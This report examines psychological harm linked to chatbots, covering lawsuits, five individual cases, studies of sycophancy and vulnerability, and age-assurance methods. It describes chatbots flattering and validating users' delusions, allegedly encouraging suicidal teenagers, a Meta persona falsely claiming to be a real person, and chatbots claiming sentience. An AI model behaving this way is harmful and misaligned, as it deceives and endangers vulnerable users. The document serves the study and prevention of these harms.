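# Restricting vulnerable users or redesigning chatbots: how to prevent psychological harm

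## Chatbot-linked harm and the four kinds of response

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Some products, such as Character.AI, offer fictional characters for company and role-play. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general-purpose assistants that many people also use to talk through their troubles. A companion chatbot can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations, and legal definitions are often broad enough to include general-purpose assistants. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users, whether or not that company built the underlying model.

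Since October 2024, bereaved families, former users and US states have sued chatbot operators over psychological harm. Megan Garcia, whose son died at 14, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nine states were suing OpenAI by October 2026. By then, a California court had combined many of the private cases into one proceeding. A disagreement about prevention underlies the suits. One approach is to keep the people most at risk away from chatbots, and another is to change the chatbots for everyone. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on how the harm comes about.

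### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model to do this by having it predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. At this stage, the model can continue text plausibly, but it is not reliably helpful or truthful.

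Developers then train the model a second time, using human judgement. In a widely used method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies, and developers adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, points out that people prefer information that supports what they already believe and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions. Validation feels good when they score a reply, whether or not it is accurate or helps them later. A model trained on such scores can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users regardless of whether they are right.

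This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers want a model that serves people well, and approval is only a proxy for that. Dohnány and colleagues call the gap "proxy failure" and compare it to using citation counts to measure intellectual contribution. They cite one study in which training meant to make replies more empathetic also made chatbots more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistaken beliefs. Users may then reinforce the pattern by returning more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

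A chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation so far, which the software gives the model each time it responds. If a user has sent twenty messages about being watched by colleagues, and the earlier replies treated the suspicion as reasonable, the next reply continues a conversation in which the suspicion is already partly accepted. With memory, the operator also stores details that the user has revealed, and the software gives them to the model in later conversations. This saves the user from repeating things and makes the chatbot seem more like a friend, but it can also carry a false belief from one day to the next.

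Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which a user voices a belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the user restates it more firmly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. Longer conversations give this loop more chances to repeat. The paper's title refers to folie à deux, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copy to adopt one of six manners, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The experiment therefore makes the loop plausible but doesn't show how often or how strongly it operates in people.

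Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, has said that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course, according to a summary of her remarks by Longreads (2025). Operators can easily miss this if their test conversations are short, since real ones sometimes run for days. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

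### The harms at issue

The lawsuits against operators cover issues from bad tax advice to the collection of children's data, but the argument over restriction and redesign mostly concerns four harms: suicide and self-harm, AI-associated delusions, emotional dependence, and violence towards others.

In the suicide cases, some plaintiffs allege that a chatbot encouraged a person who was already suicidal, or failed to direct that person to help. Others allege that the conversations themselves made the person suicidal. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning law group, makes the second claim about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, by its account, had no history of mental health problems before several months of philosophical exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on suits of this kind because, it says, first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

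AI-associated delusions are fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The press calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its psychiatrist authors have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics, but it concedes that causes are hard to infer from press reports. An emerging illness may lead someone to talk to a chatbot for hours, the chatbot may make the illness worse, or both may happen.

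Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it crowds out other people or becomes hard to give up. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that associated heavy use with greater loneliness, isolation and dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. This association does not show how far loneliness drives the use. The state attorneys general go further and allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependency. OpenAI responded in part that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average could still include a small number of very heavy users, the group the suits describe.

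Discussions of chatbot-linked violence towards others usually involve delusions. A user comes to see someone as an enemy, and the chatbot's replies appear to confirm it. Iowa's attorney general also alleges that ChatGPT has coached people to hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections into the product and will continue to improve them.

### Five people

The five people below used three companies' products, and they differed a good deal in age and health.

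Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, but his mother told The New York Times that he had no earlier serious behavioural or mental health problems. In the year he died, a therapist also diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He was already confiding in a chatbot by then, so it is unclear whether these conditions or his chatbot use came first. His mother says that the chatbot posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, engaged him in sexual role-play, and never urged him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. Character.AI declined to comment on the pending case but announced new protections for children on the day she sued, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. The company and its co-defendant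 Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he began using ChatGPT for homework the previous September and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that its replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family about them and helped him plan his death. They also say that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says that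 he reported recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the same long record can contain both the referrals and the replies that his parents describe.

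Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, had no history of mental illness. Over 21 days in May 2025, he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The conversation exceeded a million words, and Fortune (2025) reported in October that the replies validated his beliefs and encouraged grander ones. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the product drew him into delusion and destroyed his reputation. The transcript shows unusually clearly how the conversation developed, but it is less useful for judging whether Brooks had a vulnerability that no doctor had ever had reason to look for. OpenAI's general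 caution about first filings also applies to his suit.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, according to police statements reported by Fortune (2025). Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT affirmed and expanded his paranoid beliefs and portrayed the people closest to him, especially his mother, as adversaries (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit against OpenAI. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement by that estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, dates the decline in his mental health to 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. The dispute is therefore about what the chatbot added to an existing illness. OpenAI has said of mental health litigation in general that such cases involve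 many factors and that the facts should emerge in court.

Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, of New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke almost a decade earlier and had recently got lost near his home, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he had been messaging on Facebook. It had reportedly told him that it was real and invited him to a New York apartment. He fell on the way and died three days later, according to the dates in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025). His family, who blame the invitation for the journey, shared the transcripts with Reuters, whose investigation RNZ (2025) republished. Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. His case does not fit the usual categories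 of harm well, because he died in an accident and the alleged fault was romantic deception of a man who could not easily see through it.

### Four kinds of response

Lawmakers, courts and companies have responded to chatbot-linked harm in four ways: by changing who may use the product, what users know, what the product does, and who pays when someone is harmed.

Restriction denies or limits access for some users and leaves the chatbot unchanged for the rest. OpenAI, for example, sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Such rules depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birthday to an identity document. A ban on minors would have covered Setzer and Raine but none of the three adults. To restrict those adults' access, an operator would need some way to recognise illness or impairment.

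Warnings inform users without changing how the chatbot behaves, and users decide what to do with the information. The operator might state that the chatbot is not human, describe its risks, or, as OpenAI does, remind people to take a break after long use. In Wongbandue's case, the chatbot's messages insisting that it was real would have contradicted a notice that the persona was artificial.

Design change alters what the product does. The chatbot might flatter users less, keep no memory between sessions, or respond differently to distress. Operators can decide much of this themselves. The Raines, for example, allege in their complaint that OpenAI at first had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 it instructed the model to stay in such conversations and help users feel heard. A law that requires a design change or forbids a feature is a design mandate.

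If a court holds a chatbot operator liable, some of the cost of an injury moves from the injured person or their family to the company. This gives the company a financial reason to prevent further injuries, which it may choose to do through a restriction or a redesign. Plaintiffs can also ask a court to order changes. The Raines seek both damages and an order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

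The four kinds of response sometimes overlap. A version of ChatGPT that shows teenagers less violent or sexual material changes what the chatbot does, but it counts as a restriction because adults keep the ordinary product.

A single law can also combine several responses. In September 2025, Garcia asked Congress for age assurance and a ban on "romantic or sensual" chatbot output to children, which are restrictions. She also asked for safety testing and crisis protocols, and a required crisis protocol is a design mandate. Finally, she asked Congress to protect state product liability law so that families could continue to sue. Of the four kinds of response, such a law would leave out only warnings. Its ban on romantic output would depend on age assurance, because an operator cannot withhold that output from children unless it can tell which users are children.

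## Who is vulnerable: definitions and evidence

To keep vulnerable users away from a chatbot, an operator must know what makes a user vulnerable. A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than others to be harmed by the same chatbot behaviour. This vulnerability may come from a lasting trait, a temporary difficulty, or something that developed during conversations with the chatbot.

### Three meanings of vulnerability

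The most familiar meaning of "vulnerable" is a fixed status, such as being under 18 or having a diagnosis of schizophrenia. European consumer law mostly uses the word in this way. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. They instead consider the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's choices, the group is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this. Age can be checked, at least in principle, but credulity is harder to verify.

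Ethical guidelines for research on human subjects often listed whole populations as vulnerable. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the bioethicist Florencia Luna argued that such labels stereotype everyone in the group and hide the circumstances that expose a particular person to harm. She proposed treating vulnerability as a set of layers. A woman acquires one layer if she lives in a country that denies reproductive rights and another if she is poor, but being a woman does not in itself make her vulnerable. Layers can be removed one at a time, and some cause others.

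Sewell Setzer's vulnerability had several layers, and checking his date of birth would have identified only his age. It would have missed his diagnoses and his conversations with a character that, by his mother's account, posed as a romantic partner.

Vulnerability can also be temporary. Grief, sleeplessness, isolation and drug use can each make someone less able to judge a chatbot's replies. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, slept about five hours over six nights and had long conversations with ChatGPT. Its replies affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had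 prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and they cannot tell whether the chatbot contributed. A check of his age or medical history a month earlier would not have identified him as vulnerable. His care plan in hospital ruled out ChatGPT, a restriction set by people who could see his condition.

A third possibility is that the product helps create the vulnerability. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that digital vulnerability is the normal condition of consumers online. Companies design the setting in which people choose, collect data on how each person reacts, and can adjust the setting accordingly. Anyone may be susceptible at the right moment, so the directive's "average consumer" is a poor benchmark. The argument was about online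 commerce, but it carries over fairly easily to a chatbot that remembers what a user has confided. It is less helpful on severity, because even if everyone is open to influence, not everyone is at risk of delusions.

Psychiatrists make a similar distinction. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) separate cases in which a chatbot is an "amplifier" of existing psychiatric symptoms from those in which it is a "catalyst" for new symptoms in someone previously healthy. They suggest that the weaknesses involved in catalyst cases may be common ones, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

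A passing state and a vulnerability created by the product can be hard to tell apart. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusion or a suicidal crisis, and notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. Someone who is sleepless and alone may therefore have been so before using the chatbot, or become so through using it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a cycle that allows for both, in which loneliness and stress prolong use and fatigue makes it harder to check the replies against reality.

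Policies tend to rely on one of these meanings without saying so. Age limits are based on vulnerability as a fixed status, as would be a ban on adults with certain diagnoses. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the same meaning. The group wants Congress to require that chatbots express no emotion and make no promises of loyalty to users under 18 unless a verified guardian changes the setting.

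Break reminders, crisis protocols and software that looks for signs of distress treat vulnerability as a temporary state that someone or something has to notice in time. Warnings suit a person like the directive's average consumer, who can read and weigh a notice, but not a user who has stopped sleeping or has lost insight into an illness. A redesign for everyone makes most sense if the product helps create the vulnerability, or if operators can't identify vulnerable users beforehand. Liability depends least on these definitions, because a court considers one person's injury after it has happened. The court may ask what the company should have foreseen, but nobody needs to have classified that person as vulnerable in advance.

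### How often signs of trouble appear

Restricting users is most attractive if harm is limited to a small group that an operator can identify. Two AI companies have data relevant to the size of such a group, though neither dataset measures harm directly.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI then reported. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. No outside body has validated these estimates. They are more than a year old, and both the models and the number of users have changed since.

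Even if the percentages are right, they count people who showed signs of crisis while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder affect several people in every thousand, so some of ChatGPT's 800 million users would show such signs regardless of what the chatbot did. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been in crisis without it. OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging scale. Based on them, a measure aimed only at users in acute crisis would probably still have to deal with more than a million people a week.

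Anthropic's data describe conversations rather than users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

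The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions they would not endorse. They found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, which includes confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user's view of reality had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief. They regard this as a lower bound, because people often act on a belief or come to regret it without telling the chatbot.

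Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations and OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, so their similarity is a coincidence. A heavy user may account for hundreds of conversations, and the Anthropic researchers examined each conversation in isolation. To illustrate the scale, they calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality, if it behaved like Claude and had similar users. They expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

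The same study tested four "amplifying factors" that might make these problems more likely:

- treating the chatbot as an authority;
- emotional attachment to it;
- reliance on it for daily functioning;
- vulnerability, which the researchers defined by circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or social isolation.

By this definition, which required no diagnosis, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. As each factor became more severe, the rate of disempowerment potential mostly rose, and so did the share of conversations with that potential that showed signs of realised disempowerment. Authority and attachment had the strongest associations with realised disempowerment. Both describe a person's relationship with the chatbot, and an operator would have no record of either at sign-up.

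Disempowerment potential also varied by topic. It was at least moderate in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. An operator could therefore use the topic to estimate risk without knowing the user's age or health, but only roughly, since most conversations about relationships and lifestyle fell below that level.

### People who report harm

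The largest published collection of individual cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026, excluding duplicates and reports with too little detail. Of these, 95 came from the affected person and 90 from someone else, usually a close relative or partner. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

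Across the 185 reports, the median age was 35, and 13 people (7.0%) were under 18. ChatGPT was the product in 68.1% of reports and Character.AI in 8.1%. People had most often turned to the chatbot for companionship, creative or leisure use, or emotional support. The raters found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Isolation appeared in more than half of the reports, a relationship breakdown in a third and a hospital admission in about a fifth. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

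The combined figures on mental health history seem to be evidence against an identifiable group of vulnerable users. Only 32.4% of reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% a psychotic disorder, while the raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9%. These percentages differ considerably between the two sets of accounts.

| Feature coded as present | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) | All (185) |
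|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) | 32.4% |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% (form did not ask) | 5.9% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |
| Worsening of an existing illness | 14.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
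| Under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% | 7.0% |

The form for relatives and friends did not ask about previous diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only cases in which they volunteered the information. This lowers the combined figure of 32.4%, and the first-hand figure of 54.7% is the better guide to this group. The missing question may also have inflated the number of suspected first illnesses, because raters could easily take an illness to be new when the account mentioned no psychiatric history. The raters often disagreed on this item, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

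Other differences between the columns may be real. People in the middle of a delusion often do not recognise it, so relatives are better placed to report a loss of insight. Relatives may also write in mainly about the most serious cases. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, which probably raised the count for isolation.

These figures don't measure how common harm is. The people who filled in the form had found a support group and already believed that a chatbot was to blame, and nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble or never reported it. The reports don't establish cause either, since they are retrospective and unverified, with no comparison group. Morrin and colleagues describe them as a preliminary safety signal, much like early reports of a drug's side effects. They do show that reports of this kind of harm are not confined to minors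 or to people with a psychotic disorder.

Among the 86 reports with a usable date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with the product creating vulnerability, but also, as Morrin and colleagues point out, with more people using chatbots.

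*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and compared a sample of the labels with their own. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Messages declaring romantic interest or claiming sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers can't say whether these messages prolonged the conversations or resulted from them.

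This evidence documents the conversations well but provides little information about who was vulnerable. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so there are no unharmed users for comparison. Some of the logs also came through the Human Line Project, without demographic details. The two studies may therefore include some of the same people, and they should not count as fully independent evidence.

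### Minors

Minors made up 7.0% of the reports to the Human Line Project, but this does not mean that they are at lower risk than adults. Teenagers may be less likely to find a support group's form, and comparing the risks would also require knowing how many of the chatbots' users are minors. The median age in the reports was 35. If these reports are even roughly typical, most of the people harmed are adults, which suggests that an age limit would not deal with most of the problem.

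There is better evidence that young people like the chatbot behaviours that cause concern. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short chatbot conversations about a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Of the adolescents who gave a preference, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and the rest liked both equally. They felt closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more, but the difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant.

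Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, on average, than those who chose the transparent style or liked both. They also reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent style. Kim and colleagues conclude that relational chatbots may appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. However, the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had close to average anxiety. They scored 51.3 on a scale where the reference population averages 50, while the small group that preferred the transparent chatbot scored an unusually low 44.9. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Preferring the relational style is also a poor way to identify vulnerable adolescents, because two-thirds of adolescents prefer it.

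The participants only read the conversations, and nobody measured whether a preference led to dependence. The study also does not show that adolescents are more susceptible than adults. Of the parents with a preference, 53.4% chose the relational chatbot, even though they were choosing for their child rather than for themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites these results in support of its special default for minors. The results support the view that a chatbot can drop the language of friendship without becoming noticeably less helpful to young people, but they offer much less support for limiting this change to users under 18. The argument for treating minors differently rests more on general knowledge of adolescent development and on the long-standing practice of protecting children before the evidence of harm is complete.

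### Adults with a diagnosis

The case for special concern is clearest for people with a serious mental illness, although here too there are no good rates. Researchers in Denmark searched for mentions of chatbots in the psychiatric records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's services between September 2022 and June 2025. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients, and for 38 of these the notes were compatible with harm. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as learning about their condition or relieving loneliness.

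An incidence rate can't be calculated from the 38 cases. Clinicians were not routinely asking about chatbots, so the notes could easily have missed cases, and a note that links a chatbot to a delusion doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A rate would also require knowing how many patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that estimates of this use are largely absent for clinical populations. The Danish records cover only people who were already psychiatric patients, so they provide no evidence about people who were well before they started using a chatbot.

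Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, nonetheless thinks enough is known to urge caution. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His caution is reasonable as clinical advice. Delusions are already part of these illnesses, a chatbot that affirms them can plausibly make them worse, and a doctor who knows the patient can weigh that risk against the benefits. The advice would be much harder to turn into a rule about who may have an account, because an operator doesn't have the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

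A wider rule covering any psychiatric diagnosis would apply to many people. Kim and colleagues recruited families from an online research panel without looking for signs of harm, and a third of the adolescents had received a mental health diagnosis at some point. In the Human Line Project, 54.7% of first-hand accounts mentioned a diagnosis, which may mean that people with a diagnosis are over-represented among those harmed, or that they are more likely to join a mental health support group. The other 45.3% of first-hand accounts mentioned no diagnosis.

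The wider literature doesn't settle how much a diagnosis adds to the risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which only seven dealt mainly with psychosis or delusions and 36 concerned dependence. The studies of dependence associate problematic chatbot use with symptoms of poor mental health but, like the research on loneliness, don't show which causes which.

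### Everyone else

The best experimental evidence comes from people who were not selected for being vulnerable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38, to test how such endorsement affects people.

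In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial products and another less sycophantic. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other version, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

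These results held when the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Participants' judgements did not differ significantly when the reply had a warm, human-like tone, or when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person. The finding about tone suggests that a chatbot without a friendly manner can still mislead people by agreeing with them. It does not contradict the findings of Kim and colleagues, who measured closeness and trust.

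In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people. This is right in one sense, since the average effect did not depend on a fragile subgroup, and mathematical modelling suggests that sycophancy can mislead even a simulated user who reasons perfectly. But an average can hide large differences between individuals, and the harm measured in the experiments was modest. Being too sure of one's side in an argument is much less serious than believing that one's mother is a spy. No experiment has shown that the first leads to the second, and it would be unethical to try to induce the more serious outcome.

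The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Sycophancy seems to shift the judgement of ordinary users a little, while a much smaller number of people suffer severe harm. People with an existing illness are probably over-represented among those severely harmed. The number of severe cases that begin with an ordinary user is unknown. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, appears to be one. The suspected first illnesses in the Human Line Project's reports may include others, though there are doubts about how the raters identified them.

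Users may be slow to notice the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when someone had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but stayed above it when someone had come to accept a false belief. An operator that waits for complaints, or relies on users to recognise that they are at risk, will therefore tend to miss the people whose beliefs have changed the most.

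Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective and on those with a favourable attitude to AI. An age check or a medical record would not reveal either characteristic.

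## Restricting minors by checking age

Age is only a rough guide to vulnerability, but operators can check it in different ways. A rule barring under-18s from a chatbot depends on these methods, which differ in accuracy, the data they collect and how they treat people close to 18.

### How operators establish age

Self-declaration is the simplest method. Users type a birth date or tick a box, and the operator believes them. This collects almost no data and sorts honest users correctly, even those who turned 18 yesterday. Its error rate among minors is the share who lie. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in *AB 1856* (2026) that lying is easy. American companies have still relied on self-declaration for years. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, limits the data that companies may collect from under-13s, but many services only have to comply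 if they have "actual knowledge" of a child's age. In practice this has let them accept a ticked box, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI) in October 2025, it found that none had meaningful age checks and that they relied mainly on self-declaration.

Operators can also predict age from behaviour, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT since January 2026. Its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. If an account seems to belong to a minor, OpenAI moves it to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence,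 romantic role-play and some other content. OpenAI also defaults to this version when it is unsure. The user keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Because the predictions change over time, OpenAI may move an adult to the teen version after months of using the ordinary one.

A system like this can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. If OpenAI requires stronger evidence before treating someone as a minor, it will misclassify fewer adults but miss more minors. The choice matters most around 18, because people just under and just over that age have similar habits.

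OpenAI calls the system imperfect but gives no error rate in either document. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the system classed roughly 12% of minors as adults "at times". With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people. The figure dates from early 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. There is no comparable rate for adults classed as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults getting stuck in the teen version. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users a week, each percentage point of such errors would move 7 million adults into the teen version.

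Adults can correct such a mistake through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Facial estimation software is trained on photographs of people of known age and estimates the age of a new face. If it is typically wrong by two years, it can tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. An operator can add a safety margin by also asking for a document from anyone who looks under, say, 22, but many of those people will be adults. The California committee judged both facial and behavioural methods unreliable at the ages that matter most. A selfie is also sensitive data. OpenAI says that Persona deletes it within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or a predicted age.

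Identity documents are the most precise way to check the age of people near 18, because they show a date of birth. Persona checks the date on a passport or driving licence and compares the portrait with a selfie. The main error is excluding adults who have no suitable document. Transformer cites University of Maryland research that found that 2.6 million Americans had no government ID and 34.5 million had no up-to-date one, and that younger people and people of colour were over-represented among them. Document checks also collect the most sensitive data of any method. The California committee warned that people might have to send identity documents to dozens of platforms, any of which could have a data breach.

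California has chosen a different route. From 1 January 2027, its Digital Age Assurance Act will move the question of age from the app to the device. The amended statute, as published by CalMatters, works in four steps:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks the account holder (an adult, or the parent of a child who will use the device) for the main user's birth date, age or both.
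2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

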